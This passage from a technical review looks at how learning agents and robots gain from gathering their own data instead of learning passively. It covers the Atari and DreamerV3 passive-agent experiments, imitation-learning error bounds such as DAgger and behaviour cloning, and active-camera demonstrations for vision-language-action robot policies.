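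To test this, the researchers computed the passive network's targets from the active network's estimates, so both networks received the same data and targets. The passive network no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. In the copying experiment, they also removed bootstrapping by training the copy to predict the total rewards that the frozen agent went on to collect. The copy's predictions became more accurate on the recorded data, but its play collapsed. They concluded that bootstrapping makes the problem worse but doesn't cause it. The result also shows that evaluating a network on recorded data can be misleading, since a low error there was almost useless for predicting how well the network would play.

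The evidence that poor data coverage explains the passive agent's failure is stronger. When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent's score came closer to the active agent's. Making the game sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the chosen one had no substantial effect, presumably because it added few new actions to the data. Enlarging the passive agent's replay buffer mostly delayed the failure. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so the failure was not due to too little training.

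Poor coverage harms a network more than a table with a separate entry for every situation and action, because a network fills in missing values by generalising from the data it was trained on, and may do so wrongly. When the passive network shared all of the active network's layers except the last, and only that layer was trained separately, it performed about as well as the active network. The performance gap grew as more layers were trained separately. Training the passive network to match the active network's estimates for every action, including actions not taken, greatly reduced the gap and closed it in some games. The effect of network size is unclear, because the paper's main text and its appendix describe opposite trends for width and depth.

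### How much of its own data does an agent need?

In four of the games, Ostrovski and colleagues also let the passive agent play and mixed the data it gathered into its training batches. When 10% to 20% of the training data was its own, the performance gap between the passive and active agents became much smaller, and at 50% the gap disappeared.

A small share of self-gathered data doesn't always help as much. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on 55 Atari games, with the passive agent playing 10% of the episodes. It did significantly worse than the active agent, which played the other 90%. The two results are compatible, since a gap can shrink a lot and still be large. The set-ups also differed, because in the Atari test both agents drew identical batches from one shared buffer.

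Lin and colleagues wanted to explain why agents that pool their data often do worse individually than a single agent with the same total amount of data. In a team of ten, each agent produces a tenth of the data and learns from all of it. The individual members did worse than the single agent in most of the Atari games and in three of four simulated body-control tasks. Earlier researchers had often missed this because they tested the team's combined decision, and combining the policies made up for much of the loss.

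The same reasoning should apply to robots that share data. If every robot runs the same policy, the pooled data still show the consequences of that policy's choices. If the robots run different policies, each learns mostly from mistakes it would not make itself, though the variety may still help. Team members with nine different partners did better than the passive agent with one, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the wider range of situations in the data.

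These Atari agents used older learning methods from the 2010s. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with DreamerV3, a 2023 method that learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. DreamerV3 then trains the policy on the model's predictions. One might expect passive data to be enough to learn a world model, because the way a door or a robot leg moves does not depend on who recorded it.

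Passive agents nevertheless did worse in many of the 31 tasks, which included locomotion, manipulation and simple games. Chen and colleagues trained two passive agents on an active agent's data. One had the full record from the start of training, and the other received the same batches as the active agent in the same order. In a small maze, only the active agent reached the goal. Places on its final route typically appeared 650 times in its training data, compared with 55 and 37 times for places on the two passive agents' routes.

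Chen and colleagues attribute this to errors in the world model. A policy that practises inside a model can learn to exploit places where the model wrongly predicts a high reward. When an active agent goes to such a place, it collects data that correct the model. A passive agent doesn't go there until the test, when the model is no longer learning. Model errors cannot be the whole explanation, though, because in some tasks passive agents still did much worse when the researchers gave them the active agent's world model.

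Letting the passive agent gather 10% of its data restored most of the lost performance. The researchers then had the agent collect data only when its model's error on fresh test runs was more than 1.35 times its error on the stored data. This worked about as well, with the agent gathering an average of 5.7% of its data. That figure excludes the four test episodes the agent ran every 5,000 steps to decide whether it needed more data, so the reduction is smaller than it appears.

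Another agent's data can also be enough if they cover a wider range of situations. Chen and colleagues had an active agent collect data by seeking out situations that its model predicted poorly. Passive agents trained on these data generally did better than the agent that had collected them. On hard tasks, pure exploration spent too much effort on irrelevant situations, and a mixture of exploration and task reward worked better. Training on only the later half of an active agent's record, which served as expert data, gave worse results than training on the full record, because an expert visits few of the situations a less skilled agent gets into.

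Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that people who collect large robot datasets include exploration as well as expert demonstrations. They hope their findings will help with fine-tuning large pretrained robot policies, but they trained all their agents from scratch. A pretrained policy has already been trained on many more situations, so it might need to gather a smaller share of its fine-tuning data itself. It could still get worse with further training on narrow data, as the copied Atari policies did. Those policies, however, were much smaller than most VLAs and learned differently.

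### Does moving around improve recognition?

An agent that moves also sees each object from more angles, which might help it learn what the object is. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, using instructions such as "find a red ball". A simulated agent stood in a small room with two objects and learned by reinforcement to move to the correct one. The researchers kept certain combinations of colour and shape out of training. For instance, the agent might train on red balls and blue hats, and see a red hat only in the test.

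They compared the agent with a classifier that had almost the same architecture. The classifier received the instruction and the first image of each episode, and had to answer "left" or "right". On the new combinations, the agent was right 100% of the time and the classifier 80%, averaged over five training runs. The difference was far larger than the variation between runs.

This is good evidence that the combination of moving, looking and acting helped, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. Unlike the classifier, the agent received many images per episode, learned from rewards instead of labels, and could also approach the objects during the test. The classifier scored only 95% even on the combinations it had trained on, possibly because the objects were hard to make out from the starting position. Hill and colleagues suggest that the varied views acted as a form of data augmentation,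 the common practice of training on altered copies of an image. If so, a passive network trained on recordings of the agent's approach might have done just as well, but the study didn't test one.

Hill and colleagues also tested the effect of the agent's point of view. In a simple grid world, an agent learned to carry three objects to a bed and to pick up seven others. It then had to carry those seven to the bed. It succeeded 40% of the time with a fixed view of the whole room from above, and 60% of the time with a smaller view that stayed centred on the agent. The second result was close to the 63% achieved by an agent in a realistic 3D room.

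The researchers tested whether the agent had improved because the moving view hid parts of the room, which forced it to remember more. They enlarged the view until it always showed everything, and the agent still scored 64%. The benefit therefore seems to come from seeing the world relative to one's own body, which a passive learner could do using head-camera recordings. These results are also less certain than the comparison with the classifier, because each condition again had only five runs and the scores in two conditions had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

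### Exploring to train a vision model

Some researchers have agents explore to collect training data for the agents' own vision. In *ALP* (Liang, Han and colleagues, 2023), a simulated agent moved through 3D scans of 25 real homes and earned rewards for finding unfamiliar views. A single network learned to choose the agent's movements and to infer from a series of images which movements had produced them. The researchers then used the simulator to label 250,000 of the images and trained the network on them to detect objects and estimate depth.

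They tested the result in five homes the agent had never visited. The detection score was AP50, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least half. An existing exploration method scored 37.1, and adding ALP raised this to 50.3. The improvement could have come from a better starting network or from better images, so Liang and colleagues also varied one at a time. This table compares different starting networks, all trained further on the same labelled images:

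| Starting network | Object detection in unseen homes (higher is better) | Depth error in unseen homes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 38.2 | 0.596 |
| CRL, an earlier exploration method | 48.2 | 0.354 |
| ALP | 50.3 | 0.305 |
| ImageNet photographs, without their labels | 50.7 | 0.352 |
| ImageNet photographs, with their labels | 52.8 | 0.327 |

Self-gathered experience was clearly better than no pretraining, but for detection it only matched a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people had selected. ALP's advantage over ImageNet was in estimating depth, where experience of moving through rooms would plausibly help.

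Liang and colleagues also trained networks on all the images the ALP agent had seen, but without its actions. Of the two networks that started from random weights, the better one scored 43.0 on detection, compared with 50.3 for ALP. This comparison is close to the kitten experiment, since the images were the same and only ALP's network learned from the movements. But it doesn't show that a network has to control the movements itself, because a passive network could also learn from a record of another agent's actions.

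The choice of images made less difference. When every detector started from the ALP network, those trained on images from three other exploration methods scored 44.8 to 48.3, at least 2 points below the detector trained on ALP's own images.

In *Learning to Explore Informative Trajectories and Samples for Embodied Perception*, Jing and Kong (2023) rewarded an agent for finding objects that the detector had trouble identifying. These were objects that the detector labelled differently from different angles, such as a bed that looked like a couch from one side, or for which it gave a second label a substantial probability. The researchers then had the images the detector was least certain about labelled, and trained the detector on them.

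They started with a detector trained on internet photographs, which scored 24.2 in a set of simulated buildings. After training on images from an agent that moved at random, it scored 31.1. With images from the learned exploration it scored 34.1, and three rounds of exploring and retraining brought it to 35.0. Random movement achieved nearly two-thirds of the total gain, so most of the benefit came from having any labelled images from this kind of environment, and a smaller part from choosing them well.

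Jing and Kong also ran their method on a real robot in a 60-square-metre test house. Training on 170 selected images raised the detector's score from 79.1 to 97.3. They tested it on only 50 images and did not compare the selected images with randomly chosen ones, so it is unclear how much the selection contributed.

### Can an agent learn to investigate by imitation?

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence that passive training can be enough. The study tested whether an agent could learn to experiment purely by imitating recorded experiments. In the simplest task, some of five variables, A to E, influenced others, and the pattern of influences changed in every episode. The agent could set one variable at a time and observe what happened to the rest. After five such steps, it was told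 to make a particular variable as large as possible.

The training data came from an expert program that tested each variable in turn, worked out the pattern, and chose the best action. The agent learned from this data by behaviour cloning and never acted during training. In every training episode, D had no influence on E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the agent on patterns in which changing D was the best way to increase E. The agent ran its own experiments, discovered the new connection, and earned nearly the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far.

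The agent could also adapt its experiments to each episode. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in that episode. The agent learned to test each of those five once and ignore the others, even when it had never seen that combination of five.

This result can be reconciled with the Atari results because the agents had to learn different things. The passive Atari network had to estimate the value of every action, including actions that were rare in its data, and a single overestimate could ruin its play. A cloned policy only has to reproduce what the expert did. The expert's experiments also followed a simple routine, so the agent had little chance to drift into situations the expert had never met, a common problem for imitators in longer tasks. Although the agent was passive in training, it gathered its own data during the test and remembered the results when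 choosing an action.

A robot could learn the card task from the first section in the same way. If the demonstrations show the operator looking at the card and then reaching for the matching object, the robot can learn to look first and use what it sees to choose the object. Demonstrations by an operator who already knew the colour and reached straight for the object would not teach the robot where to look for the colour.

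Agents needed more help with harder tasks. In one task, the agent saw images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and had to experiment to find out which of these properties earned a reward. It learned to do this much more readily when it was also trained to predict written explanations, such as a statement that shape was the property that mattered. Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a now-outdated language model from 2022. After seeing four examples, Chinchilla could apply the experimental strategy to a property that had never been the correct one in those examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

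All these tasks were small, with only a few possible experiments and more training episodes than the agent could use. Lampinen and colleagues still expect agents with some active training to generally develop more robust strategies than purely passive ones, partly because an imitator that sees only correct behaviour gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

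## Why do small mistakes grow in an agent that controls its view?

The mismatch between the images a cloned policy trains on and those it receives when it acts is a case of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes between training and use but the right response to each input stays the same. Covariate shift can come from outside, as when somebody installs a classifier's camera in a darker room, but a policy can also cause it through its own actions. If the policy turns the camera slightly too far, the next image differs slightly from those in the demonstrations, which makes another mistake more likely.

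*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer et al., 2021) describes a self-driving car that learns from a human driver. Drivers hold the brake for many frames in a row, so in the recordings the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly. A car that receives its own last action as an input can do well in training by repeating it. Once it brakes by mistake, that action becomes its next input and it keeps braking. A gaze policy might learn the same shortcut, since an operator watching a card keeps the neck still for long stretches.

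### How fast do mistakes add up?

Consider a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. On average over the steps, the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. Imagine that the expert and the policy run side by side from the same start, with the same chance events. They stay in the same state until the policy's first mistake, so the probability that this mistake comes at a given step is at most the policy's error rate at that step on the expert's states. These rates add up to Tε. After the first mistake, the training data guarantee nothing, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. There are at most T such steps, so

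J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T × Tε = J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost and π* is the expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, take this bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell and note that on some problems the cost really does grow this fast.

Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of error per step and never recovers, and the task takes 100 steps. The policy is off course at step t with probability 1 − 0.999ᵗ, which adds up to about 4.9 steps off course over the task, compared with a bound of 10. In a 200-step task, it spends 18.8 steps off course, almost four times as many. If the policy instead recovers after one step, it spends about 0.1 steps off course in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one.

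Ross and colleagues prove a linear bound for a policy that errs at rate ε on the states it reaches itself. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Start with the expert in control of the whole task, then let the policy control the first step, the first two, and so on. Each extension adds at most u times the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at the new step. After T extensions,

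J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

With u = 1 and the figures above, the bound is 0.1. If a mistake adds a cost of ten even with the expert's help, u = 10 and the bound is 1. If nobody can undo the mistake, as when a robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

The two formulas measure ε on different states. A policy that errs on 0.1% of the expert's states might err on 5% of its own, and then even the linear bound would be 5. Interactive training therefore has to make the policy accurate on the states it reaches.

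Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) to train a policy on the states it reaches itself. The algorithm trains a first policy on demonstrations and lets it act. An expert then supplies the correct action for each state the policy reached, and the algorithm adds these examples to all the earlier data and retrains. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies has an error on its own states within about 1/T of the lowest error that any single policy of that type could achieve on the collected states. The proof assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex loss function (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), which neural networks generally do not have.

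Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a simple controller steered from the screen image. When the controller was trained only to copy a human driver, adding more laps did not make it fall off the track less often, because the laps were similar and showed few recoveries. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labelled images each. In a Super Mario game, a character trained to copy an expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get free.

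The gain was smaller in a handwriting test, where a program read words one letter at a time and used its previous answer as a clue to the next letter. DAgger raised its accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. Only that clue depended on the program's earlier choices, whereas the whole image from an active camera can depend on earlier choices.

The controllers in these tests are long outdated, but the problem remains. *Physical AI*, a survey from October 2026, warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once a robot acts on its own observations.

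### How a camera loses its target

Suppose a camera has a 70-degree field of view and starts with its target in the centre. The target leaves the image once the camera has drifted more than 35 degrees, which takes only five 8-degree errors in the same direction. If each error were equally likely to go left or right, the camera would lose the target after 25 errors on average, and after just five errors one time in 16.

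This assumes that the policy never corrects itself. While the target is visible, its position in the image shows which way to turn. Suppose the policy removes half of the offset at each step, then adds a new 8-degree error, always in the same direction. The offset approaches 16 degrees and the target stays in view. If the policy removes only a fifth of the offset, the offset grows towards 40 degrees and the target leaves the view at the tenth step. After that, the image contains nothing the policy can use to correct the drift. A fixed camera would keep showing the target unless something blocked it.

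The robot can still sense its neck angle through proprioception, so it could return to an earlier pose. An empty view is also evidence that the target is somewhere else, and an agent that kept a belief state over locations could use that evidence to plan a search. But a cloned policy will probably search only if the demonstrations include searches, and a skilled operator's demonstrations include few because the operator seldom loses the target.

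A wrong belief can also go untested. In the card task, suppose the robot reads "red" through the glare, is 90% sure, and then lets its head drift away from the card. It now sees only the bare table, so it stays 90% sure. One time in ten the card is green, and the robot lifts the wrong object without seeing anything that contradicts its choice. The passive Atari agents described earlier had a similar problem, because their data contained nothing to correct their mistakes.

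Robots with moving cameras sometimes lose their targets. In the failure analysis of *EgoAVFlow* (2026), a method that imitated human viewpoints accounted for more than half of the failures in which the target left the view. The paper attributes this to the method having no objective for keeping the target visible. This share is a poor measure of how often each method would lose its target, because many attempts with competing methods had already failed at the grasp.

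Moving the camera to a good view can also cause errors if the policy wasn't trained on that view. In *Observer-Actor* (2025), one robot arm positions a camera for the other. When the best view at test time differed greatly from the view in the demonstrations, the gripper was more likely to appear in unfamiliar positions in the image, and errors compounded. Spigler likewise found that an unfamiliar starting pose hurt policies with a head camera the most.

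### Three regimes of covariate shift

How much damage the shift does depends on whether the policy can represent the expert's behaviour and whether the expert has visited the states that the policy reaches. Spencer and colleagues use these two conditions to define three regimes:

| Regime | Can the policy represent the expert? | Does the expert visit the states the policy reaches? | Extra cost of behaviour cloning |
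|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Approaches zero with enough data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least 1/C times as often as the policy | At most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | Up to T²ε |

With the earlier figures and u = 1, the bound is 0.5 for a policy that reaches some states five times as often as the expert (C = 5). At C = 100, the bound is 10, the same as in the hard regime.

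Spencer and colleagues show that in the Goldilocks regime, a simulator can replace further help from the expert. Running the policy in simulation reveals which states it tends to reach, and the algorithm gives more weight to demonstrations from those states. In the hard regime, some of those states have no demonstrations, so training requires an expert who can respond to the policy's mistakes.

The researchers also ran behaviour cloning on seven standard control tasks, none of which involved aiming a camera. With 25 demonstrations, it nearly matched the expert on most tasks. On a simulated walker, for example, it scored 5,349 to the expert's 5,496. The researchers concluded that the tasks belonged to the easy regime and were poor tests of compounding error.

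An active camera can push a robot towards the hard regime. Spencer and colleagues name partial observability as one reason a policy may be unable to match its expert. For example, a policy that receives only the current image cannot match an operator who remembers the card's colour. The demonstrations are also unlikely to include views from after the camera has lost its target. A longer memory would help with the first problem, and recordings of operators searching for a lost target would help with the second.

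### When is behaviour cloning enough?

The quadratic bound treats ε as a given number. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask how much error remains after training on n demonstrations. They study behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for assigning a low probability to the demonstrated action. For a deterministic expert that the policy class contains, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

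J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here J stands for reward instead of cost, R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the task does not appear in the bound, so if the only reward is 1 for success, a longer task has the same bound, provided it does not require a larger policy class. This is reasonable when one network with the same parameters handles every step. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows linearly with T.

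The bound avoids the quadratic growth because more demonstrations reduce the chance of any mistake in an episode. Longer demonstrations also contain more examples. In the earlier calculation, a 0.1% error rate gave roughly a 10% chance of a mistake in 100 steps. If 200-step demonstrations kept the chance of a mistake per episode at 10%, the error rate per step would halve. The policy would then spend 9.7 steps off course, compared with 18.8 at the old rate.

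Under these assumptions, Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method can improve on this dependence on task length for every policy class. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the imitator noticeably worse relative to the expert. They gave the imitator the same network architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. When an imitator can't do this, the dependence on length can return, and that is likely for a robot with a moving camera and little memory.

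In the same paper, Foster and colleagues construct a problem in which seeking information speeds up imitation. The learner has to work out which of two possible experts to copy, and one state would reveal the answer. The expert never visits that state, so behaviour cloning can't make use of it. DAgger can't either, because it doesn't explore deliberately. A learner that deliberately visits the state needs only a few episodes. They call the example somewhat contrived, but suggest that maximising information could be a useful principle for interactive imitation.

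### Why continuous actions are harder

Robots usually choose continuous actions, such as turning the neck by 12.3 degrees, and a learned policy almost never matches the number exactly. If every mismatch counts as a mistake, the error rate is close to 100% even when the errors are tiny, so guarantees based on counting mistakes are uninformative for deterministic continuous actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore measures the size of the error.

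Errors can grow exponentially even in systems that look safe because the effect of any small disturbance dies away exponentially. For some of these systems, the error in execution after T steps is provably at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the achievable training error, up to a cap. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result covers every algorithm that learns only from demonstrations, does not know the system's dynamics, and produces a smooth, memoryless policy whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state.

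The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations contain too little information for the learner to tell which system it faces, so a policy that imitates them well will be unstable in at least one of the two, and its small errors will grow there.

This is a worst case, so it doesn't conflict with the good results on the simulated walker, which also has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues prove the stronger result that, when the system may be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. They also prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. All of these results assume the policy observes the full state, so losing sight of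 a target is an additional difficulty.

### Action chunks, noise and corrections

Executing actions in chunks is one remedy. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual argument that fewer calls to the policy mean fewer decisions at which errors can compound. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) adds an argument from stability. If a system settles down without feedback, the effects of an error fade during a long enough chunk, before the policy can react badly to them. The execution error then stays within a constant multiple of the training error, however long the task is. Low-level controllers that track a commanded hand position often give robot arms this stability.

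The proof again assumes that the policy observes the full state, so it leaves out a drawback of using chunks with an active camera. If a chunk turns the neck 40 degrees the wrong way, the target leaves the camera's view before the policy can use another image.

Zhang and colleagues analyse noise injection for systems that need constant feedback to remain stable. An expert performs the task while a program adds small random disturbances to the executed actions. The recording keeps the action the expert intended, so the policy learns the correction and not the noise. The noise pushes the system furthest in the directions where errors would grow most. Some demonstrations must be recorded without noise, because noise shifts the average path and a policy trained only on disturbed runs may learn the shifted path. If the dynamics and the expert's policy are smooth and the expert can recover from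 small disturbances, noise injection prevents errors from growing exponentially without querying the expert again.

In simulation, noise injection matched more complicated interactive methods on a running robot. On a humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger, which could perform badly when poor early policies led the robot into unhelpful states. For a gaze policy, disturbing the neck by a few degrees would produce examples of re-centring a target but rarely of finding one that had left the view, so an operator would have to demonstrate that separately.

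Human corrections can cover such cases, but DAgger is awkward for people to use. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) explains that constantly switching between the policy's actions and the expert's can make a robot oscillate, which makes it hard for the expert to give good corrections. In a variant called human-gated DAgger, the expert watches, takes over when the robot gets into an unsafe state, and returns control once it is safe. This tends to work well in practice, although a long intervention can take the robot far from the states the policy would reach by itself.

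With an active camera, what the expert can see also matters. A supervisor standing beside the robot can see that the lost card is to the left. But if the policy receives only an image of a bare table, and the card is just as often to the right, it cannot learn from that image which way to turn. It also needs the neck angle or a memory of earlier images.

### Learning from deployment

A robot can also learn from its own attempts at the task. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) did this in *π*0.6* with a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. They first adapted the VLA to each task with demonstrations, then had it attempt the task. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator took over in some attempts to correct mistakes.

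A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success. The researchers used its predictions to judge whether an action had led to more progress than expected, and labelled the action positive or negative. They labelled every human correction positive. They then retrained the VLA on both positive and negative actions, with the label as an extra input, and set the label to positive when they ran the robot again.

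The final model completed more than twice as many espresso drinks and difficult laundry items per hour as the version that had learned from demonstrations, and it failed about half as often. For assembling cardboard boxes, each round of training used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections. Throughput fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often caused the earlier policy to fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

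Amin and colleagues do not think corrections alone would have been enough. Corrections disrupt the robot's work, vary in quality, and do little to improve subtle aspects of performance such as speed. In this system, corrections mainly fixed large mistakes and showed the robot solutions it had not found itself, while the robot refined the details through its autonomous attempts.

These are strong results for recovering from manipulation errors, but they don't test whether a robot can find a target it has lost sight of. The robot had one stationary camera between its arms and one on each wrist, with no separately movable head. Its exploration relied mostly on random variation in the policy and on human interventions. A robot that had turned its head away from the target might rarely find it again by chance, and would then have few successful searches to learn from.

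## What do robots learn from people who show them where to look?

A person can show a robot how to search for something only if the recording captures where the person looks. Most demonstration set-ups don't capture this, because the operator looks wherever is useful while fixed cameras or cameras on the robot's wrists record a different view. Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this an observation mismatch in *Vision in Action*, because the robot learns from images that may lack what the person relied on.

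### Recording a person's viewpoint

The usual solution is a headset like the one used for TAVIS, which lets the operator see through the robot's camera and move the camera by moving their head. Some systems mount the camera on a neck, and others on an extra robot arm. The operator controls the arms that do the task with handheld controllers or a matching pair of arms. At every time step, a computer stores the images and the positions of the camera, arms and grippers. The policy then learns to predict these positions, so it learns to move the camera by imitation, as it does the arms and grippers.

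In *Active Vision Might Be All You Need* (2024), Chuang, Lee and colleagues built such a system, AV-ALOHA. It has two arms with grippers and a third that carries a stereo camera. Each step of a demonstration contains 21 joint positions, seven of them for the camera arm.

A robot arm can't keep up with a human head, and the delay between turning one's head and seeing the view change can cause motion sickness. Xiong and colleagues' system, Vision in Action, avoids this delay by building a 3D model of the scene from the camera's latest colour and depth images. The system uses the model to draw the view from the operator's current head position in under 7 milliseconds, while the camera catches up. Six of eight first-time users preferred this to ordinary video, although their demonstrations took slightly longer. The robot's neck is a six-jointed arm with an iPhone at the end, so it can lean and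 peer into things as well as turn.

### Gains over fixed cameras

Chuang and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations of each of seven two-armed tasks with every camera running. They then trained separate policies on seven combinations of the active camera, fixed cameras and wrist cameras. The table shows the best success rate with and without the active camera:

| Task | Best with active camera | Best without |
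|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg (simulated) | 46% | 48% |
| Insert a stick into a slot (simulated) | 62% | 78% |
| Hang a package on a hook (simulated) | 34% | 44% |
| Pour a marble between thin tubes (simulated) | 14% | 10% |
| Thread a needle (simulated) | 52% | 44% |
| Insert a key into a hidden hole (real) | 30% | 20% |
| Pick an object from a covered box (real) | 60% | 40% |

In the first three tasks, the fixed cameras already showed what mattered, and the active camera did not help. Chuang and colleagues suggest that a fixed camera makes learning easier because an object in a given place always appears in the same part of the image. The active camera did better on the four tasks with hidden or tiny parts, but the evidence is weak. The two differences on the real robot were 6 successes against 4 and 12 against 8, with 20 attempts per set-up. The policies are also now outdated. *Learning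 to Look Around* (Sen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also reported benefits on three tasks from using a movable neck instead of a static wide-angle camera.

Vision in Action showed a larger gain on three longer tasks. In the first, the robot opened a bag, looked inside and took out an object (150 demonstrations, 10 test runs with unfamiliar objects). In the second, it found a cup on one of two shelves, passed it to its other hand and put it on a saucer hidden under a second set of shelves (125 demonstrations, 20 test runs). In the third, it found a lime, put it in a pot and placed the pot on a trivet (260 demonstrations, 20 test runs). The average success rate was 45 percentage points higher with the active camera than with a fixed chest camera and two wrist cameras. Adding the wrist cameras to the active camera lowered success by 18 points, perhaps because the extra images distracted a policy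 trained on so few demonstrations.

All these policies learned from the same demonstrations, in which the operator had relied only on the active camera. Its images therefore showed what the operator used to choose every action, while the chest camera's images often did not. An operator working from the chest camera might have found another way to do the task. The 45-point difference shows how much a policy loses when it can't see what the operator saw, and it may overstate the active camera's advantage over the best possible fixed-camera system.

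The policy in Vision in Action receives only the current image and the robot's posture, so it has no memory of where it has already looked. It could still search for the cup, because the operators always checked the lower shelf first and the robot could learn to look up whenever that shelf was empty. But the lime could be on either side, and without memory the robot may keep checking the same one. Xiong and colleagues list this as a limitation.

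### Using recordings of everyday life

Headset demonstrations require a robot and an operator, but a person wearing a head camera can record where they look while doing ordinary chores. In February 2026, *Act, Sense, Act* used such recordings to train a VLA called CoMe-VLA. The human data was 800,000 samples (22.2 hours at ten samples a second) from two public collections, which include people cooking and repairing bicycles. The robot data came from headset demonstrations of five tasks, with 100,000 samples (0.9 hours) for each.

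The robot has a head on a wheeled base, so it can't copy a person's neck and leg movements directly. CoMe-VLA predicts where the viewpoint should be and which way it should face, relative to the start of the recording. In the human data, these targets come from the tracked position of the person's head. The robot follows a simple rule to carry out the prediction. It uses its wheels if the viewpoint has to move across the floor or turn by more than about 40 degrees, and otherwise turns only its head.

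Training had three stages:

1. Using the human recordings, the model learned to judge whether a sub-task, such as finding an object, was complete.
2. Using the same recordings, it also learned to predict head and hand movements.
3. It continued with both objectives on the robot data.

While running, the robot uses the judgement from the first stage to determine when to switch instructions, for example from finding a croissant to picking it up.

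The five tasks included finding a dustbin elsewhere in the room and lifting two bowls to find a hidden cylinder. In 30 attempts at each task, CoMe-VLA succeeded 83.3% of the time. The best of four other policies reached 16.7%, although it had four times as much robot data. Those policies had no human recordings, so *Act, Sense, Act* also varied the training data for CoMe-VLA itself:

| Human samples | Robot samples per task | Success rate |
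|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400,000 | 42.7% |
| 400,000 | 400,000 | 72.0% |
| 800,000 | 400,000 | 87.3% |
| 800,000 | 100,000 | 83.3% |

With equal robot data and no human recordings, CoMe-VLA was already 26 points ahead of the best alternative. The human recordings added another 45.

In September 2026, Zhou, Pang and colleagues increased the data to more than 1,000 hours of human and robot recordings in *ActiveScale*. They trained π0.5, a VLA from 2025, on equal numbers of human and robot examples. The human examples were household activities filmed with head cameras. The path of the person's head was the target for the robot's camera, and the paths of the wrists were the targets for its hands. They measured each path relative to the camera's pose at the start of a short window, because different kitchens have no common coordinates. They then adapted the model to each of five tasks with 150 headset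 demonstrations. Their robot's camera is mounted on a third arm, which can move it sideways and up or down as well as turn it.

In 20 attempts per task, ActiveScale succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 30% for π0.5 trained only on the headset demonstrations. In one task, the robot had to fetch an object from under the table. π0.5 sometimes stalled without trying to grasp anything, while ActiveScale turned its camera towards the object.

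ActiveScale also had a short visual memory and extra training in estimating its camera's pose, so not all of the 40-point gain came from the extra data. When Zhou and colleagues left out only the large-scale training stage, performance dropped overall, but the success rate did not change on a task of putting a vegetable in a pot and covering it.

Neither study trained a version without the human head movements, so neither shows how much they contributed beyond the recordings' information about hands, objects and the order of steps.

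### Training the camera separately from the arms

In *SaPaVe*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence that training a robot where to look helps, because they trained this skill separately. They began with 200,000 examples, each with an image, an instruction and the camera movement that suits them. An algorithm computed the movements, without human demonstrations, and GPT-4o drafted the instructions, which people then corrected. These examples are easy to produce because they don't depend on a robot's arms or hands.

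In the first stage, the researchers trained a small add-on to a vision-language model, along with an output network that turns the camera up, down or sideways. In the second, they froze the add-on and used a mixture of the camera examples and robot demonstrations to train the camera output and a separate output for the arms and hands. They separated the outputs because most vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn from fixed cameras, and adding camera movements to a VLA's existing actions can disrupt what it has already learned.

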